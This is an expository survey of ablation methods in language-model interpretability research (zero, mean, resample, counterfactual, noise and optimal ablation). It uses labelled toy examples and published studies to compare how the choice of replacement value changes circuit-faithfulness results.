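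Ablating a head can also be ambiguous when researchers want to know how it influences one other head. Miller and colleagues point out that every later component receives the result of an ordinary ablation, so the model's answer may change through other connections. Researchers can avoid this by ablating an edge, which means giving the altered activation to one later component and the original to all the others. They can also isolate a complete path from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

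Part of a head's output may be the same on every input. Suppose the made-up head also outputs a third number that is always 10, and later components need it to work. Replacing the head's output with zeros removes this constant along with n and p, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve information that is constant across it. What counts as constant depends on how the researcher forms the replacement. A single average over all positions in a sentence keeps the 10 but erases anything that depends on a word's position, whereas a separate average for each position keeps both.

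Ablations in GPT-2 can also be ambiguous because the network rescales the residual stream according to its overall size before passing it to each layer's heads and MLP. Removing a large vector can therefore change how strongly everything else in the stream affects the next step, even if the vector contained no information about the task.

### Values and combinations that no input produces

Some replacement values never occur naturally. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, a pair of values that no input produces. In the made-up head, n is always 1 or −1, so neither the zero nor the −0.5 in the table ever occurs.

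Geiger and colleagues' standard way of giving activations a high-level meaning cannot interpret an activation that no input produces. To interpret an activation, one takes an input that produces it, runs the algorithm on that input and reads off the corresponding variable. Setting n to zero makes the subject neither singular nor plural, so an algorithm with only those two options makes no prediction about the verb. The three-variable model covers this case, but only by treating the value as another way of switching the head off.

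Copying an activation from another input avoids this problem but still creates an unnatural combination of activations. A head's output is a fixed function of earlier activations, so only one output is consistent with them. If the experimenter copies the head's output from "The manager" into a run on "The managers", that output indicates a singular subject while other parts of the residual stream may still indicate a plural one. In causal inference this would be a failure of positivity, because every output but one has probability zero given the earlier activations.

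The experimenter can still run the network in such a state and observe the result. But the result may not reflect how the network works on ordinary inputs, and checking this requires separate experiments.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Despite the phrase "ambiguous effects" in its title, Mueller's paper is mainly about two other problems. Both can arise even when everyone agrees on the replacement value.

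Redundancy is one source of ambiguity. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock hard enough to shatter a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. Likewise, a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time may miss two that are each enough to activate a third. The phrase "without this head" is also ambiguous, because later heads could either respond to the head's absence, as they do in an ordinary ablation, or be held at their original activations. The two differ in GPT-2 small, where backup name mover heads take over when the main ones are ablated.

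The other problem is that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The boulder didn't cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. Mueller found a possible example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had identified a feature, a direction in activation space, that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but the circuit it found did not show how the feature arose. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself instead of on the final answer, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences.

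The evidence for these problems is uneven. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add, in which case ablating each one has a measurable effect. On a fixed input, setting neuron A determines the value of neuron B, because the rest of the network is fixed apart from whatever A changes. This weakens the case that chains will usually break, which relies partly on the point that many neurons influence B, so A alone is unlikely to determine its value. A better reason to expect broken chains is that A can also affect the output by routes that bypass B, and these effects may cancel the effect through B. The boulder, for example, both threatens the hiker and prompts the hiker to duck.

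Mueller writes that setting an activation to its mean, or to its value in an unrelated context, is "not fully principled" but can still establish a sufficient condition for causal dependence. This holds for the weak claim that if some replacement changes the output, the output depends on the activation. It doesn't follow that the output depends on the plural, or that every way of removing the head would have a similar effect. A single null result doesn't show independence either, as the last row of the table illustrates. Mueller advises injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, which helps because it tests more than one value.

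### Where the comparison with cholesterol breaks down

An interpretability researcher can check for this ambiguity directly by saving the exact replacement activation, repeating the run, and then trying a different replacement on the same sentence to see whether the result changes. The people running a cholesterol trial can miss the ambiguity, and they can't check for it by returning a patient to the same starting point and giving them the other drug.

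In other respects the problem is harder in networks. High HDL with low LDL counts as Medium by the definition of total cholesterol, but there is no comparable definition of which vectors count as the absence of a head. A vector of 768 numbers also has far too many possible values to test, whereas Spirtes and Scheines' example has only two ways of reaching Medium. Finally, an experimenter can put a network into states that it would never reach by itself, while drugs have to work within the limits of a living body.

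Knowing all the numbers is also different from knowing what they represent. Someone who knows about HDL and LDL can describe a treatment in terms of the causes that affect the heart, but an experimenter who has written 768 numbers into a network may not know which combination of them later components use to identify the subject as plural.

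## What does each replacement value remove, and which question does it answer?

An experimenter may not know what a head's 768 numbers represent, but can still work out which part of them a replacement removes. Any activation is the sum of two parts:

A(x) = μ + d(x).

Here μ is the component's average activation over the reference distribution, and the deviation d(x) is the activation on input x minus μ. Because μ is the same for every input, only d(x) can carry information about which input the network is processing.

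Zero ablation removes both the average and the deviation, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the average and replaces the deviation with one from another input. The table includes three other replacements that researchers use. Each replacement takes the place of a in M_A(x, a), the network's output on x with the component set to a. In the table, x′ is a random reference input, ε is random noise, and π(x) is an input that resembles x but lacks the information under study.

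| Method | Replacement for A(x) | What happens to the activation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Average and deviation both disappear | What does the network do if this component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Average of A(x′) | Average stays, deviation disappears | What does the network do if this component gives its average output every time? |
| Resample | A(x′), with results averaged over many draws | Average stays, another input's deviation replaces the original | Does it matter which input the component responded to? |
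| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Whatever x and π(x) have in common stays | Does the output depend on the component's response to this particular difference? |
| Counterfactual mean | Average of A(π(x′)) | The average over paired inputs replaces everything | What does the network do if the component gives its average output for inputs that lack the information? |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε | Original activation stays, with a disturbance added | How sensitive is the output to a disturbance of this size? |

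The ABC average that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI task is a counterfactual mean, because no name is repeated in the ABC prompts.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of x, and partial if it can depend on x. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the paired input usually shares most of its words with the original. If a head encodes the sentence template, for example, copying its activation from a prompt with the same template but different names preserves that information. This is useful for questions about names, but a small effect doesn't show that the head contributes nothing to the task. Someone also has to devise pairs of prompts that match almost word for word for each new task. Li and Janson note that suitable pairs may not exist for some tasks, especially general ones.

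Noise leaves even more of the original activation in place. Causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores facts, adds noise to the vectors that represent the input words. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also define noise ablation as adding noise to the input, written A(x + ε). Li and Janson instead describe it as adding noise to the component's own activation. In both versions, the result depends on the amount of noise. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) points out that noise may have no effect if it is much smaller than the activation, so a null result could mean that the experimenter added too little.

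### A component that outputs 4 or 6

A made-up example shows how the first three methods can give different results. A component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. The loss is the mean squared difference between the ablated network's output and the original output over all inputs.

Suppose first that the network outputs the component's activation, a. Zero ablation causes an error of 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the rest, so the loss is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, which is always wrong by 1, so the loss is 1. Resampling inserts the right value half the time and is wrong by 2 the other half, so the loss is 2.

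Now suppose the network's output is (a − 5)². This equals 1 on every input, because 4 and 6 are both one away from 5. Zero ablation changes the output to 25, a loss of 24² = 576. Mean ablation changes it to 0, a loss of 1. Resampling leaves it at 1, so there is no loss.

| Replacement | Loss if the output is a | Loss if the output is (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 576 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |

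Mean ablation does less damage than resampling in the first network and more in the second. The first network's output depends on whether the activation is 4 or 6. Both methods remove that information, but resampling also substitutes the wrong value half the time. When the output equals the activation, the mean-ablation loss is the variance of the activation, and the resampling loss is twice that. The zero-ablation loss is the variance plus the squared mean, here 1 + 25 = 26, so only 1 of the 26 comes from losing information about the input.

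The second network depends only on how far the activation is from 5, so it makes no difference whether the activation is 4 or 6. Resampling correctly shows that this information doesn't matter. Mean ablation causes a loss because it sets the activation to 5, which the component never outputs naturally, and the network then produces an output it never normally produces.

The other methods require further choices. If an experimenter pairs each input with one that has the opposite activation, counterfactual ablation gives a loss of 4 in the first network and 0 in the second. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the activation gives losses of 1 and 7, while a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.01 and about 0.04.

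### Averaging activations and averaging effects

McGrath and colleagues emphasise that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling inserts many different activations and averages their effects. In the first made-up network, the average output is 5 with both methods. In the second, it is 0 with mean ablation and 1 with resampling. The methods give the same average output when equal changes in the activation always cause equal changes in the output, but can give different averages otherwise.

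With resampling, the order of the calculations can matter too. The loss of 2 in the first network comes from calculating the squared error for each draw and then averaging. Averaging the outputs first would give 5 for every input and a loss of 1, the same as with mean ablation. The order makes no difference for a metric such as the change in a logit, because the average of the changes equals the change in the average.

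McGrath and colleagues used resampling on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a person played, and replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with the heads' output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. On average, this reduced the layer's direct contribution to the original answer to roughly zero, but the effect varied considerably between replacement prompts. They conclude that resampling needs a fairly large number of replacement prompts. Mean ablation needs only one run per input once the experimenter has calculated the average.

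The direct contribution is what the layer adds to the answer's logit without going through later layers. By the paper's formula, it changes in proportion to the layer's output if the network's final rescaling stays fixed, so mean ablation, which averages the 15 activations first, would have given the same average. Any disagreement between the two methods would have to come from the rescaling or from the response of later layers. That response was strong in this model, making up for about 70% of the reduction in the answer's logit when middle layers were ablated.

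### The case against zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing to test explanations of how a network works. The method randomly swaps activations between inputs, but only activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. A correct explanation should therefore leave performance unchanged.

Redwood Research uses resampling because it takes "this component doesn't matter" to mean that the component's activations contain no information relevant to the task, although later layers may still rely on those activations having their usual size and spread. Resampling tests this claim directly because it preserves the usual range of activations and breaks only their connection with the current input. The stronger claim that later layers never use the component is less realistic, since replacing its activation with an enormous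 number would wreck the network even when the component seems to have no role in the task.

On this view, zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network from the one under study. Redwood Research gives three ways this can go wrong. The first is that zero or the average may be unlike any activation the component produces, as 5 is in the made-up example. The network was never trained to behave sensibly at such a value.

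The second is that the effect on measured performance can be unpredictable. Suppose a network predicts a number, and setting one component to its average raises the predictions. If the predictions for the test inputs were already too high, mean ablation makes them worse, and the component seems to help. If they were too low, mean ablation improves them, and the component seems to do harm. The component may contain no useful information in either case. In the second made-up network, mean ablation instead lowers the output from 1 to 0. This removes the error if the correct answer is 0, but raises the squared error from 1 to 4 if the correct answer is 2. Resampling leaves the output at 1 in both cases.

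Third, zero and mean ablation remove variation that the network depends on. Redwood Research illustrates this with a network trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. The network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation are the same, and both cause the network to switch to M3. Performance barely falls, so M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on a different input. Because this output looks normal, the network continues to use M2 and performs much worse.

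In this example, zero or mean ablation does not show that the network doesn't use M2, but it does show that the network can work without it. An experimenter who only resampled would find that M2 is in use but miss that it has a replacement. The large fall in performance under resampling also measures the harm from a misleading M2, which may be much greater than the harm from removing M2.

### The case for the mean

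The main objection to resampling is that an activation from another input can push the network towards a different specific answer, as well as failing to help it find the right one. If an experimenter replaces the output of a head that copies "Mary" with that head's output on a sentence about Gary, the replacement removes support for "Mary" and adds support for "Gary".

Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that no training input produced. In the first made-up network, deletion accounts for a loss of 1, and resampling adds another 1 through spoofing.

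Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, defend mean ablation as a way to withhold information. They argue that if later layers can't have the component's actual value, the average is "the most general estimate" of it. The mean is the best constant for the first made-up network, where it gives a loss of 1 and every other constant gives more, but not for the second, where inserting 4 or 6 on every input would cause no loss. Optimal ablation searches for the best constant directly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that random samples may be preferable because the mean can be off-distribution.

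The dispute depends largely on whether the experimenter wants to test a claim or measure an amount. Redwood Research's claim is that a component contains no information relevant to the task. If that is true, and nothing else depends on the component's activation matching the rest of the network, it shouldn't matter which input the activation comes from. Any loss from resampling is then evidence against the claim, whether deletion or spoofing caused it. Mean ablation is a worse test because it can cause a loss even when the claim is true, as in the second made-up network.

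But resampling can exaggerate how much the network benefits from the information. Mean ablation is better for measuring this when the network's response is close to linear, although its result is hard to interpret otherwise.

Redwood Research had trouble interpreting the scores from causal scrubbing, its own method for testing explanations. It used the method to study induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A simple explanation of these heads preserved 35% of a small model's performance, and a revised explanation preserved 86%. On this scale, 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. The improvement suggests that the revision captured something the first explanation had missed. But a few months later, one of the researchers wrote that he had been wrong to think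 he knew how to interpret such numbers. He couldn't say whether a low score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions.

### When zero is the right value

Zero ablation is a poor test of whether a component contains relevant information, but it suits other questions, such as what it would take to build a behaviour from nothing. If a proposed circuit omits a head that supplies a constant later layers need, mean ablation preserves that constant, so the circuit may still reproduce the behaviour. Zero ablation removes the constant and the circuit fails, which shows that the circuit alone is not enough to rebuild the behaviour.

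Zero is also a reasonable replacement value when the aim is to change a model. Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text by cutting a few of the 11,611 connections between its components. In one search, they found 12 connections to cut and replaced what passed through them with zero. In another, they found 84 and used the mean. On toxic prompts, the average toxicity of the continuations, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.328 with zero and to 0.280 with the mean. The replacement value is part of the edited model, so the researchers could judge it by how well that model behaved. The two searches used different settings, so the figures don't show which value works better in general.

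Zero ablation is harder to interpret when researchers use it to find out what a component does. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that became active after models were trained to reason step by step. They zeroed the outputs of about 5 to 10 of these heads and tested the models on problems such as those from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They describe a difference in performance as strong causal evidence that the heads are a critical part of the model's reasoning.

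In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a related model with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also zeroed heads they had identified using trivia questions, and the smaller model's score fell to zero on all four tests. One of these was GPQA, a set of science questions that is normally multiple choice, so guessing should score about 25%. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers. The heads may have provided information about each problem, or later layers may have needed the constant part of their output, and zero ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

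The result of zero ablation can depend on how the network is written. The first made-up network could instead have a component that outputs −1 or 1, followed by a step that adds 5. Its output would be the same on every input, but the component's average would now be zero, so the zero-ablation loss would be 1 instead of 26. The losses for mean and resample ablation would remain 1 and 2. Zero ablation therefore partly measures where the network stores a constant, which may have no bearing on how it processes different inputs.

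Zero has a clearer meaning in networks trained with dropout, because later layers learn to process it as a missing component. Li and Janson consider zero ablation an accurate measure of deletion in these networks. This applies best when training dropped whole components of the kind the experimenter ablates. Ordinary dropout sets individual numbers to zero at random, so it would almost never set all 768 numbers of a head's output to zero at once. McGrath and colleagues say that zero is typically off-distribution unless training included dropout of whole layers.

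Retraining a network with dropout so that zero ablation works better produces a different network from the one the researchers wanted to understand. It also tends to make components duplicate one another's functions, because the network has to perform well when any of them may be missing. Li and Janson conclude that the measurements would be more accurate but perhaps less useful, since it would be harder to trace a behaviour to a few components.

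However, a network can develop backups without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might explain the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without any dropout, and its later attention layers still partly compensated for an ablated layer.

### Natural activations in unnatural combinations

An activation copied from another input may still be inconsistent with the network's other activations. Li and Janson don't think every such inconsistency is a problem, because later layers may respond to the original and copied values in the same way. Even a natural combination of activations may not be a fair test, because it can make the network treat the input as a different one.

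The problem grows when an experimenter resamples several components separately. Suppose two components always output the same number, either 4 or 6, and the network outputs their squared difference, which is always 0. If both replacements come from one random input, the output stays at 0. If each comes from its own random input, the numbers differ half the time, the output is then 4, and the average squared-error loss is 8. This loss arises because resampling pairs 4 with 6, a combination that never occurs in the original network even though each value does. Setting both components to zero or to their average would leave the output at 0.

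Separate resampling can also make a network look better than it is, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Suppose two components always add the same error to the answer, either +1 each or −1 each. The answer is then always off by 2, so the squared error is 4. If the experimenter resamples the components separately, their errors cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. An explanation that overlooked the connection between the components would therefore seem to account for more of the network's performance than it does.

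Redwood Research reduces the problem by using a single random input for all the supposedly irrelevant activations that feed into a component. Without this rule, the result would depend on whether the researchers described a layer's attention as one component or as several heads. Different parts of the network can still receive activations from different inputs. In a test on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs, and the network kept 72% of its performance. Some of the lost 28% may have come from breaking connections between activations that normally occur together. Redwood Research would count that loss against the explanation too, because a complete explanation would include any connections the network relies on.

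## How much do published findings change with the replacement value?

The made-up components show that different replacement values can give different results, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Researchers have tested this by repeating an experiment with a different value. This usually changes the size of an effect. Sometimes it also changes which components seem important, and occasionally it reverses the conclusion.

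### Faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages over ABC prompts. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several variations. Using activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated edges, the connections between components.

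Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full network does. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version comes closest to testing that claim. Miller and colleagues argue that such a score would have reduced the original researchers' confidence and might have led them to include different edges.

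Even with mean ablation, the score depends on how many prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they used more. This is probably because an average over a few prompts still partly reflects the particular names in them. If so, resampling is the extreme case, since it uses only one prompt.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in a four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. When they ablated edges, the circuit scored significantly higher with average activations than with activations resampled from another prompt. The researchers who proposed the circuit had resampled whole heads. Miller and colleagues suggest that those researchers might have trusted it less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had replaced the edges with averages.

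### When the replacement supports a wrong answer

The largest change was in a circuit that helps the language model Pythia 2.8B recall which sport a famous athlete plays. The circuit's score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit out of football, baseball and basketball. The score fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a paired prompt about an athlete in a different sport, but it was much higher when they used average activations.

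Guessing among three sports would give a score of 33%, and the model scores roughly that when all its components are set to their average activations, so a score of 0% is worse than guessing. The paired prompt was always about a different sport, so the inserted activations supported a specific wrong answer. Miller and colleagues call this resampling, but it is closer to counterfactual ablation because each prompt has a chosen partner. In the IOI test, the inserted activations mostly support names such as "Gary", which aren't part of the comparison between "Mary" and "John". That may be why resampling does less damage there.

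The 0% result also doesn't refute the study that proposed the sports circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that its researchers wanted to find where in the model the recall happens, not a set of components that could do the whole task alone.

The same shift in the baseline affects benchmarks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding important components, partly by their interchange intervention accuracy. The baseline for this measure is 0 when the replacements come from a paired prompt, but about 0.5 when they are zeros, presumably because the network then guesses between two answers. A raw score of 0.55 would therefore be far above the baseline with paired prompts but barely above it with zeros. The paper rescales the zero-ablation scores to correct for this.

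### Which components seem important

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring activations from the intact version. One adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary word vectors. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The choice determines the activations in the rest of the network while the researcher restores a single component, although neither method is a replacement value for that component.

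They first tested how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words. The noise result fits an earlier claim that the model retrieves facts in its early and middle MLP layers. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping produced sharper peaks than noise.

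For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary". They counted a head as detected if restoring it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. The two methods detected different heads. With probability as the metric, changing the name detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither of the duplicate-token heads. Adding noise detected two S-inhibition heads, no name movers and one duplicate-token head.

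Noise also made one first-layer head appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that the head helps by detecting that "John" is repeated. Zhang and Nanda found that this head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but largely stops when they add noise. The head receives the noisy word vector directly because it is in the first layer.

Later heads also behaved differently. On intact prompts, the name movers' average attention to "Mary" was 0.58. With noise, it was 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so how much of the lost performance these heads seem to account for depends on the replacement value.

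The results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts. Both methods missed most of the name movers when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every version of the experiment detected all three.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) compares zeros and averages as replacement values while shrinking GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for a single task. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, ablating one component at a time. If the model's predictions barely change, the method permanently removes the component and either leaves nothing in its place or replaces it with its average output, a constant.

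When the task was completing three-letter acronyms such as CEO, zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation could shrink it by 33% with every answer still correct, leaving two attention heads and all of the MLPs. (These percentages exclude the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors.) Zero ablation also gave less consistent results from run to run. The pattern was similar for IOI and for a task in which the model must give a war's end year that is later than its start year.

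Accuracy can be misleading on the year task. With zeros as the replacement value, accuracy jumped to 100% when the model had shrunk to about half its size. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the model had started to answer "99" every time, which counts as correct for any start year.

Mean ablation also kept heads that better matched the circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. This is weaker evidence for using the mean than it seems, because those researchers had tested their IOI and year circuits with averages or with activations from other prompts, and both preserve information that never varies. Miller and colleagues warn that comparing an automated method with a supposedly true circuit can mislead if the two rely on different kinds of ablation. In the acronym task, some heads outside the hand-found circuit pass on information about word positions. The method has to keep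 these heads under zero ablation, but can replace them with a constant under mean ablation.

The replacement value can change which method for finding important components looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution*, several methods that rely on gradients (how quickly the output responds to small changes in an activation) did well with paired prompts but much worse with zeros, possibly because zero is often further from the original activation than a paired activation is, and the response to a small change is a poor guide to the response to a large one. The paper's own method did well with both values.

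In at least one study, the top-ranked component stayed the same when the replacement value changed. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked first whether its activation was replaced with zero, an average or an activation from another prompt, although the size of the effect differed. However, Zhang and Nanda note that this layer has a large influence on GPT-2's output whatever the task, so its stable rank is little evidence of whether the ranking of more specialised components would be equally stable.

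### Conclusions that survive a change of value

The most extensive check comes from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested whether removing the circuit for one task damages that task more than it damages others. They studied five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions.

To build a task's circuit, they scored every component on each of 1,000 examples and kept those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They built some circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and others from individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching without patching each component separately.

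Li and Subramani then measured necessity and the specificity gap. Necessity is the extra accuracy a model loses when they ablate the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and type, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy a model loses on a task when they ablate that task's own circuit instead of another task's, in percentage points. They measured both using zeros as the replacement value, then repeated the main experiments using averages over altered prompts that have a different right answer. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

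| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Their conclusions are the same with either replacement value. Ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks damages other tasks almost as much as the circuit's own task, while ablating a circuit of neurons mostly damages its own task. The accuracy losses under the two values correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on the scoring method.

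Results for individual models changed more. For RelP's neuron circuits, switching the replacement value from zeros to averages lowered average necessity from 0.49 to 0.36 in one version of Llama 3.2 and raised the specificity gap from 17.9 to 29.3 points in one version of Gemma 2. Someone who needed a precise figure for a single model would still have to say which replacement value produced it.

Some of the agreement is unsurprising because the circuits can be large. On addition, EAP-IG's top 10% for a typical example in Gemma 2 2B includes almost 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model is unlikely to do arithmetic well without them, whatever values replace their outputs. This explanation doesn't extend to the neuron circuits, which contain a much smaller share of the model and showed somewhat weaker agreement.

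Li and Subramani changed the replacement value only when testing circuits, not when finding them, so their results don't show whether zeros and averages would pick out the same components. They also didn't try resampling. The scoring method did affect which components they found. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

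*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B, which ablated the five heads that seemed most important for GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered the model's score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3. These figures varied by about 6 or 7 points between samples of questions, so the difference between them may be noise. On simpler arithmetic, the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6 points, so the conclusion that the chosen heads matter holds with either replacement.

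Zero and mean ablation must have similar effects when the average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) gives an example with weights, the numbers a network learns in training, instead of activations. The researchers damaged parts of a model by setting weights to zero, then tried averages instead. The average of a whole weight matrix is tiny compared with the weights it replaces, and the shift in the model's predictions typically differed by only about 2% from the shift with zeros. With a separate average for each column of the matrix, the difference was about 55% (both percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scale). The model's generated text also changed more with column averages.

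### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested circuits both by removing them and by removing everything else. The circuits consist of individual MLP neurons and similarly small parts of attention heads. The model has the same basic design as GPT-2 small. Removing 13 components changed a prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. Oskin also kept only eight components at the position of the prediction and set all the others there to zero, and the model still gave the same answer. Keeping eight random components instead did not produce the original answer in any of 115 predictions.

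The difference between these two kinds of test may help explain why other studies disagree about how much the replacement value matters. Li and Subramani and the GSM8K researchers removed a circuit and measured the damage, and their conclusions held up when the replacement value changed. Miller and colleagues and García-Carrasco and colleagues kept a circuit and replaced much of the rest of the network. The replacements then supply a large share of the activity that the circuit receives, which would explain why the choice between them matters more.

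Oskin's finding that eight components are enough may depend on the use of zeros. Many components contribute against the token the model predicts, and their combined contribution is about twenty times the net contribution in the token's favour. Replacing these components with zeros removes their contributions, whereas replacing them with averages might preserve much of their effect, and eight components might then be too few.

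### A reversed conclusion in an informal experiment

Removing a single head can also give contradictory results. The clearest example is an informal experiment a hobbyist posted on an online forum, so it deserves much less weight than the studies above. The hobbyist used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, and the hobbyist wanted to know which attention head in that layer was responsible.

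Setting the output of head 3 to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any of the other heads reported. The hobbyist had begun to write this up as a simple circuit of one head and one feature. But replacing the head's output with its average raised the feature's activation by 7%, and doing the same to the other heads in the layer didn't noticeably reduce it. For another feature and another head, zero and the average both reduced the activation by about 30%.

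The hobbyist thought the results disagreed because an output of zero never occurred in training. Another possible explanation is that the average was calculated over the test sequences, which all contained a repetition. As with an average over IOI prompts, mean ablation would leave any signal of a repetition in place, so the 7% rise doesn't show that the head is irrelevant to the feature. An average over sequences without repetitions would be a better test.

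## Is there a best replacement value?

Li and Janson argue that one replacement value is better than the rest for measuring a component's importance. They want to know the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without the component, so they argue that an experimenter should use the replacement that reduces performance the least. They call this optimal ablation.

To answer this question, the experimenter may change only the component's activation, because the aim is to learn about this model, not a retrained one. The replacement must also carry no information about the current input, so the ablation must be total, which rules out counterfactual ablation. "Performance" means how closely the ablated model's output matches the original model's, averaged over the evaluation distribution. Li and Janson call the shortfall the ablation loss gap.

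They want the best performance because an ablation can do damage both by removing information (deletion) and by inserting misleading information (spoofing). If two total ablations remove the same information and one does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible network would give each label a probability of 0.5. If an experimenter instead copies the component's activation from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1. Li and Janson measure loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match and infinite when the ablated model gives zero probability to an answer that has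 a nonzero probability under the original model. Removing the component's information therefore gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while copying the activation from the other input gives an infinite loss.

### Why no other total ablation has a lower loss

For any constant a, let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter sets the component to a on every input:

g(a) = average over x from D of L(M_A(x, a), M(x)).

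The optimal constant a* minimises g(a). Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a lower loss. If another method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its average loss is g(a) whenever the draw equals a. Its overall loss is therefore an average of g(a) over its draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw is the same.

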